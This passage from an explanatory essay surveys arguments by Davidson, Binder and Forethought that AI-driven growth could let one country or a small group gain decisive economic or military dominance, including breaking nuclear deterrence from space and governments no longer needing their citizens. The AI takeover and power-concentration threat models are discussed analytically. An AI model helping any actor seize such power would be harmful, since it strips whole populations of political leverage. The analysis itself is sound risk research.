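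A rival that expected to fall further behind might also attack while it still had a chance. If two countries had equal arms production today and only one could double it every year, that country would outproduce the other two to one after a year and four to one after two. A longer doubling time would make waiting less dangerous and leave more time for a settlement. Attacking factories might be harder than sabotaging AI projects, because a few large data centres hold much of the computing power, while an industrial economy has thousands of sites.

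### What would make a lead decisive

A four-to-one lead stays at four to one if both economies keep doubling at the same rate. Davidson describes how an economic lead could become decisive if growth kept accelerating, so that larger economies grew faster than smaller ones. A country or trading bloc with over half of world output could then outgrow everyone else if it also stopped its technology from spreading.

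The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson writes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. China could instead pass half of world output if it came to lead in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial build-out. But Britain's rise took generations, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether a country could gain that much in a few years.

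No country makes everything it needs to keep growing, so cutting off trade would reduce output. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden break in trade cuts every country's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a government that wanted to dominate might accept the loss.

Keeping technology secret looks harder. Rivals can copy published methods, hack into companies and take apart any robot they manage to buy. Davidson thinks blocking all this would require a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a group of allies or by a small group that had seized power. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replied that leaks would become much rarer once AIs did all the research, because no human would know the secrets. The commenter thought even a small nation with a long enough head start could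 outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a strict embargo. Such secrecy might protect software and factory methods, but rivals could still dismantle any robot they bought.

Military dominance might require a smaller lead. Forethought's podcast page suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year advantage in technology, which would be enough for dominance. That figure presumably comes from economies recently doubling about every 30 years, but that growth included a lot of new technology. An economy that doubled by building more of the same factories, as in Binder's model, would have twice as many of today's weapons without gaining a 30-year lead in technology.

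A country with far fewer factories could still use nuclear missiles to deter an attack. The industrial leader's advantage would be decisive only if it could destroy or intercept those missiles. In *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, a November 2026 podcast episode from Forethought, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss whether the United States could do this from space, and whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to break nuclear deterrence but not use them.

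### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Whatever gives a government a decisive advantage over other countries could also give it an advantage over its own people. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a successful coup far more likely.

Binder describes a slower change that could happen without a coup. Like Duvenaud, Binder thinks governments answer to their citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can already ignore their people, and often do. Binder writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". A small country with automated factories could also have far more firepower than a populous one without them, so governments would have less reason to want a large population.

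While physical automation lags, a government still needs people to mine ore, repair vehicles and fight. But the lag does less to keep it dependent on workers' taxes, because office workers pay much of the income tax in rich countries. If the government taxed AI companies instead, its revenue would depend on a few firms long before robots ran the factories.

Armies may also stop needing most of their soldiers before factories stop needing workers. Manufacturers already make millions of drones a year, and flying one doesn't require the dexterity that robots lack. Miners and mechanics could then still halt the economy by refusing to work, but the government would no longer have to ask other citizens to use force against them.
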